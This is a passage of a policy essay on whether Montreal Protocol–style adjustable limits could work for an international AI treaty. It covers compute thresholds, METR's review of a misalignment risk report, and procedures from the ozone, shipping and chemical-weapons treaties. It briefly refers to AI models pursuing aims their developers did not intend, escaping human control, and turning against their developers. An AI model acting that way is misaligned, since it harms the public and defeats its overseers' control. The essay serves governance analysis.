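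Compute is also a poor guide to what a model does. The same number of operations could produce a system that predicts the shapes of proteins or one that breaks into computers. Testing the finished model is a more direct way to assess harm, but the tests are still weak. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would reveal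 a higher risk.

A treaty needs more than a plausible best guess. The ozone panels could tell governments how many years sooner the ozone layer would recover with a particular limit tightened. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a limit on AI.

AI also lacks an independent physical check. Illegal CFC-11 leaked into air that scientists could sample from another country, but a trained model leaves no such trace. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, which tells them something about its capacity but very little about what the computers are doing. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud companies already track the size of customers' training runs for their own purposes. These records are useful, but they come from companies, as do the figures that chemical manufacturers give their governments, which for HFC-23 fell far short of what scientists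 found in the air.

### Producers and substitutes

Few companies made CFCs, although sources count them differently. Maxwell and Briscoe put the number of major producers at fewer than six. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a figure of 15 manufacturers in total. Either number was small enough for governments to know whom to regulate.

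Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that few organisations can produce it. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute to train a leading model. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Chinese companies are some months behind, but they publish the best models that anyone can download. Customers eventually ran out of CFC-12 if DuPont stopped making it, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using and copying it after its developer stops offering it. A treaty could still limit the few companies able to train new models, but it would have much less control over models that people have already downloaded.

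The lack of a substitute is probably a bigger problem. HFC-134a cooled a car about as well as CFC-12, and drivers hardly noticed the change. The AI equivalent would be a safer model with similar abilities at an acceptable price. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that safer designs might be slower to develop and less useful, a drawback researchers call a safety tax, and that competition would then favour unsafe systems. They also admitted in 2023 that there was little evidence for the safer designs they hoped to build.

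A company with better safety methods might still support strict rules because they would burden its competitors more. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and recommend that regulators look for companies that stand to gain. The Chemours case is a reason for caution, because a company may want rules that favour its own method over a better one.

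### Shared harm and military advantage

CFCs damaged the ozone layer over every country that made them, though the harm was uneven. According to EPA figures, the United States would have benefited from cutting its emissions even if every other country had refused to cut theirs.

Some possible AI disasters would likewise harm the country that built the system, for example if it escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic. But many people disagree about how likely such events are, and governments can see that other harms, such as those from cyberattacks on a rival, would fall mainly on somebody else. A country that slowed its own AI development would also remain exposed to the risks from everyone else's, so it might give up income and influence without becoming much safer. This is far closer to a prisoner's dilemma than ozone was.

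AI's military value is a further obstacle to an adaptive treaty. CFCs and halons had military uses, including fighting fires, but no country expected to dominate another by owning more of them. Many governments do expect AI to bring a strategic advantage. The ozone treaty offers almost no guidance on this problem, and the nuclear record is more relevant. One study in Hatz's review contrasts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Countries that are behind in AI would probably raise the same objection to a limit that froze the present ranking.

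### The pace of change

The ozone treaty's timetable suits a problem that changes slowly. Chlorine from controlled chemicals falls by about half a percent a year, so a four-year-old scientific assessment still describes the atmosphere fairly well.

AI changes much faster. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

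Suppose an AI treaty had the ozone treaty's adjustment rules and a yearly meeting in November. If a government had proposed a new limit in April based on the March results, the parties could have voted on it in November, and it would have taken effect around the middle of 2027. The evidence would have been badly out of date before the vote. METR cautiously agreed with Anthropic mainly because the company's models had limited abilities, so a rapid gain in ability would weaken METR's reason for agreeing. However, a test score does not measure danger, and other abilities may improve more slowly.

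### What the ozone negotiators lacked

A fair comparison with AI uses the ozone problem as it looked in 1987, before the treaty had helped to solve it. The science was unsettled. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and researchers still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole. European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering, and DuPont still said there was no imminent hazard. Governments signed the treaty anyway, so disagreement about AI risk does not by itself show that an agreement is impossible.

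Substitutes were not ready either. Industry had said it could develop them within about five years, and nobody was making HFC-134a on a commercial scale. The treaty helped make substitutes available by giving companies a market to compete for. Governments might create a similar market for AI safety by setting a limit that made it profitable to show that a model was safe, but they would first need a way to verify that a company had shown this.

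AI regulators even have some advantages. Advanced chips can be counted, large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. In 1987, by contrast, CFCs were already in millions of refrigerators, cars and spray cans around the world.

However, the disputes of 1987 were about something scientists could measure. Within weeks of the signing, the research flights into the ozone hole had produced strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone. Researchers who disagree about whether an AI model would turn against its developers have no experiment of that quality, though better tests might provide one. Even then, governments would have to agree to limit a technology they expect to help them against their rivals, a problem the ozone negotiators never faced.

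## Building the same features into an AI treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI contains no limit that its parties could tighten. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use (Council of Europe, 2024).

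### What exists at the end of 2026

The convention would also be hard to amend. The Committee of Ministers, which includes only Council of Europe members, has to approve an amendment, and every party then has to accept it before it can take effect 30 days later. Under that rule, the ozone treaty's London Amendment would have taken 22 years to enter into force instead of two.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

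International scientific advice on AI is further along. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts who report once a year, and the Assembly can change the panel's terms with another resolution. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is not based on a treaty, so its organisers can change its scope and timing themselves. In October 2025 they began publishing short updates between the main editions, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

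On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

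| Instrument | Legal force | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | Approval by the Committee of Ministers, then acceptance by every party |
| UN scientific panel | Advisory | A new General Assembly resolution |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisory | A decision by its organisers |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | A new text that the signers accept |
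| Guterres's framework | A proposal | Negotiations have yet to produce a text |

None of these sets a binding limit that parties could adjust. Most of the other international efforts listed in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) are strategies, principles or declarations. Governments can revise those easily, but the revisions are not binding.

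The closest working example of an adjustable limit is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that number, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

### What treaty proposals say about updating

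Many proposals for an AI treaty rely on a similar threshold, but they set it at widely different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals also differ on how often to review the threshold. One draft treaty has the parties meet at least once a year, while two researchers on compute thresholds recommend revising the number as often as every couple of months.

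Scholefield and her co-authors propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Government AI safety institutes would test models above the threshold during development, and if they found a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. This would be much faster than a vote of all the parties, but it would give technical bodies a power that the ozone treaty reserves for governments. The proposal contains no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. At the time, China had no single official institute, but five organisations together did similar work.

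In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) kept scientific advice separate from rule-making. They suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert agreement, and named the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as one of three models. They expected the commission to have trouble copying those models because little research on the risks of advanced AI existed then, whereas the latest climate assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. They also thought AI might change too quickly for a formal intergovernmental body, and that less official panels might respond sooner.

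Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a different idea from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention left the limits for later, but Finke would set them first for AI because AI moves so much faster. Governments would cap training compute at once, then work out the conditions for raising the cap. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

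That last rule makes Finke's agreement more fragile than the Montreal Protocol. When ozone negotiators fail to agree, the existing limits stay in force, but keeping Finke's cap after five years requires a new agreement, so a government can end the cap by refusing to renew it.

Scholefield and colleagues do not use the ozone treaty as a model. None of the three proposals adopts its adjustment procedure.

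### One clause and three kinds of news

To see what an adjustment could do for AI, take an invented treaty with these rules:

1. An annex sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the initial training of a model. Parties must not allow anyone to exceed it unless an independent body tests the model.
2. A panel of experts reports every year on whether the threshold still fits the evidence.
3. The parties may adjust the threshold by the ozone treaty's voting rule, and the change binds all of them six months after formal notice.
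4. Any other change requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Suppose the panel reports that the threshold is too high, because better algorithms now produce dangerous abilities with fewer operations. The parties can vote for a lower number. This is the kind of problem that adjustments were made for, although the timing is awkward. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The 1995 ozone adjustments took 14 months from the deadline for proposals to taking effect. If the operations needed fell at the same rate as the cost, they would drop over 14 months by a factor of

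10^(14/24) ≈ 3.8.

A threshold that was right when a government proposed it would be almost four times too high by the time it became binding. The parties could address this by adopting a schedule of reductions, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did for CFCs. The threshold might fall to 3.2 × 10²⁴ after one year and 10²⁴ after two, and the parties could correct the schedule after each yearly report from the panel. But a falling threshold would soon cover many smaller developers, and it would not address models that had already been released.

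Now suppose the panel reports that models are gaining ability from a source the annex does not count. A company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training, which is under the threshold, and then another 4 × 10²⁴ for later training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the annex counts only the initial training.

The parties could lower the threshold to 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cover this company until it moved more of its computation from initial to later training. If it used 5 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training and 7 × 10²⁴ for later training, its total would stay the same, but its initial training would again fall below the threshold. To close this gap, the parties have to count later training, which requires an amendment under rule 4.

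Compute used to run a finished model is harder to count. A model can do better on a hard problem by working on it longer, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this extra compute. Training happens once, but the compute used to run a model grows with the number of users, so a weak chatbot with a billion users could exceed a limit that a far more capable system with ten users would not. Finke points out that better training data can also improve a model without extra operations, which no method of counting operations would capture.

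The founders could prepare for some of this by listing several kinds of compute at the start and giving some of them a weight of zero. If the treaty expressly allowed it, the parties could later raise a weight by adjustment. This would be quicker than the ozone treaty's approach to HCFCs, which were first listed only for reporting and could be limited only through later amendments. But governments would have to give broader consent, since a state could not tell when it joined how much of its industry the treaty would eventually cover.

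Finally, suppose the panel reports that the main harm comes from thousands of modest AI agents, working for different banks, that react to each other and set off financial crises. Each agent is far below the threshold, and the founders had worried instead about a single very powerful model that escaped control or helped someone make a weapon.

Lowering the treaty's threshold until it covered the banks' AI agents would subject much of the software industry to tests designed for another danger, and each agent might pass because none is dangerous alone. The parties would need experts in finance, a new measure of risk, and rules about how banks use agents. They would also need a legal basis for covering bank failures in the treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took seven years to make a comparable change for HFCs, which came from an industry they already regulated.

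| News | Would an adjustment work? | What the parties would need |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too high | Yes, though perhaps too slowly | A lower number or a falling schedule |
| Ability comes from an uncounted source | No | A quick way to add items, or zero weights agreed in advance |
| The main harm is a new one | No | A broad purpose, new obligations and different experts |

### Adding items without a full ratification

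Some other treaties have faster ways to add items than the amendment process in the ozone treaty. Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a government that does not object to a change is treated as having accepted it. Governments adopted this method in the 1970s because the older one had failed. They had amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times, and none of those amendments ever took effect.

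Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, governments circulate a change to a technical annex at least six months before they vote on it. If two-thirds approve, the others have at least ten months to object. The change takes effect six months after that period ends unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects is usually exempt, but it counts as a non-party for that rule, and other countries can still apply the rule to its ships when they enter port.

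In July 2011 governments used this procedure to add energy-efficiency standards for new ships to an annex on air pollution. The vote was 49 to 5, with China and Brazil among those against, and the standards took effect in January 2013. The annex had dealt mainly with pollutants such as sulphur, so tacit acceptance extended it to a different harm, climate change, in about 18 months. This was easier because the new rules applied to the same ships and the same inspectors checked compliance.

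The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection:

1. A party sends a proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the convention, who assesses its consequences within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
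4. If any party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.
5. The change normally binds every party 180 days after notice of its approval.

Governments first used it to add chemicals after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of these chemicals, and Russia soon proposed another list. In January 2019 the Council backed the first proposal but not Russia's, and Russia then objected. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, after Russia had dropped part of its list. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

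Each procedure treats an objection differently:

| | Ozone adjustment | MARPOL annexes | Chemical weapons schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it add new items? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of one objection | Prevents consensus, so the parties may vote | Exempts the objector | Forces a decision by all parties |
| Can a party stay in the treaty and refuse the change? | No | Usually | No |
| Shortest usual time from proposal to effect | About 12 months | About 22 months | About 12 months if nobody objects |

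The chemical weapons procedure looks like the best of the three for adding a new kind of compute to an AI treaty, because it can extend the list and an objector cannot exempt itself. An opt-out is tolerable in shipping because ports can inspect foreign ships, but a country that opted out of an AI limit could train a dangerous model without its developers needing access to foreign ports.

The Novichok case also shows that a good procedure doesn't ensure governments will use it promptly. A Russian chemist revealed the existence of these agents in the early 1990s, before the convention took effect in 1997. Governments left them off the schedules for two decades, partly for fear of spreading information about how to make them, and added them only after an attack.

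### A broad purpose and a precise list

The missing entry did less damage than it might have, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Using Novichok in Salisbury was therefore already illegal. The schedules only determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories inspectors may visit.

An AI treaty could copy this combination. A broad clause would oblige governments to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm across borders, and a precise annex would list the models they had to report and test. The broad clause would give parties a legal basis for responding to harms the founders did not foresee, much as the Vienna Convention's mention of climate helped supporters of HFC limits.

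The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the weapons ban depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, whereas a developer could build a dangerous AI model without meaning any harm. A vague duty to prevent catastrophe also leaves a company with little idea of what it is allowed to do, and governments might accuse each other of breaking it whenever they disagreed about risk.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a compromise proposed by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas. Countries would start with a broad framework convention that lists the later protocols and sets timelines for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's convention has a similarly broad purpose and allows for further instruments, but it sets no timetable for negotiating them.

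### Speed, votes and pressure to loosen

A fixed review date forces governments to discuss a limit but not to change it. The default outcome if they do nothing matters more than the review date. American growers' yearly permissions to use methyl bromide shrank because each one expired, so an AI treaty would benefit from putting expiry dates on exemptions while leaving the limit itself in force.

Even yearly reviews could be too slow in an emergency. The treaty could let a small council cut the threshold by up to two-thirds for six months, renewable once, if the expert panel reports a serious new danger. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a two-thirds cut would offset about 11 months of progress, nearly enough to cover the gap until an ordinary adjustment took effect. The cut would lapse unless the parties confirmed it.

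Governments might misuse such a power, for instance to stop a rival's training run just before it started. Requiring a finding from the panel first would reduce that risk. Pausing a single model, as Scholefield and her co-authors propose, would affect fewer developers than lowering the threshold for everyone. But it relies more on testing, and Britain's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

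Who can block a change depends partly on how many countries are in each voting group. The ozone treaty requires separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. The committee that runs its fund follows a similar rule so that neither donors nor recipients dominate, as the Stimson Center notes. In an AI treaty, one group might be countries with companies that train models above the threshold, and the other might be everyone else. If only the United States and China were in the first group, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both. With five countries in that group, it would take three to block a change.

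If votes were weighted by computing capacity, the United States could block any change alone, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is there. That would be worse for every other country. The parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped a similar rule, based on consumption, in 1990.

Pressure to loosen a limit would probably be stronger than it was for CFCs, because a higher compute threshold could be worth a great deal to a few companies. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger has passed. Others might try to keep the limits even after AI becomes safe.

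The Montreal Protocol requires the same majority to tighten controls as to loosen them. An AI treaty could make loosening harder. With 100 parties voting, 67 votes might be enough to lower the threshold, while raising it might take 75 votes and a published finding by the panel that the risk had fallen. However, governments may refuse a strict limit at the start if they know it will be hard to undo, and 26 countries could block an increase even if the first threshold turned out to be needlessly low. Letting the ordinary majority raise the threshold for two years would allow for such mistakes while keeping the stricter rule for permanent increases.

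### Would powerful states accept a vote?

All of these rules assume that the leading AI powers would let other countries vote on a technology they consider strategic. That assumption is doubtful. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have removed the great powers' veto over punishments for violators. In February 2026 the United States voted in the General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, even though the panel can only give advice.

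A powerful government can also weaken majority rule by applying pressure outside the meeting. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, were due to use tacit acceptance to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

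Some researchers conclude that a binding treaty is out of reach for now. Scholefield and colleagues report that these researchers would instead strengthen existing institutions, standards and voluntary declarations until governments are ready for more. This is realistic, but the fastest developers can ignore voluntary texts.

Supporters of an AI treaty can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which the United States, Russia and China all accept that two-thirds of the parties can change the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals over their objection. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because by the 1990s these governments saw little military advantage in nerve gas, and they do not see AI that way.

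A right to leave might make voting easier to accept. Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and members would need time to respond if an outsider caught up. If the treaty also copied the ozone treaty's six-month delay before an adjustment takes effect, a government that claimed such an event could leave before a change it disliked became binding. The treaty would probably collapse if the United States or China left, so either could use the threat of leaving much like a veto.

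Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading countries might handle urgent risks first, although it could be harder to enlist others later. According to a study Hatz cites, a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable. Hatz also describes how quickly the politics can shift, giving the example of 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed nuclear proposals that would normally have looked naive.

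The best reply to the objection is that adjustments can be useful even if no country is ever outvoted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, and they still avoided the wait for ratification. A treaty that gave the United States and China each a veto could keep this advantage, provided both wanted the limit to work. Their legislatures would still have to accept future changes in advance, which Congress declined to do for methyl bromide.
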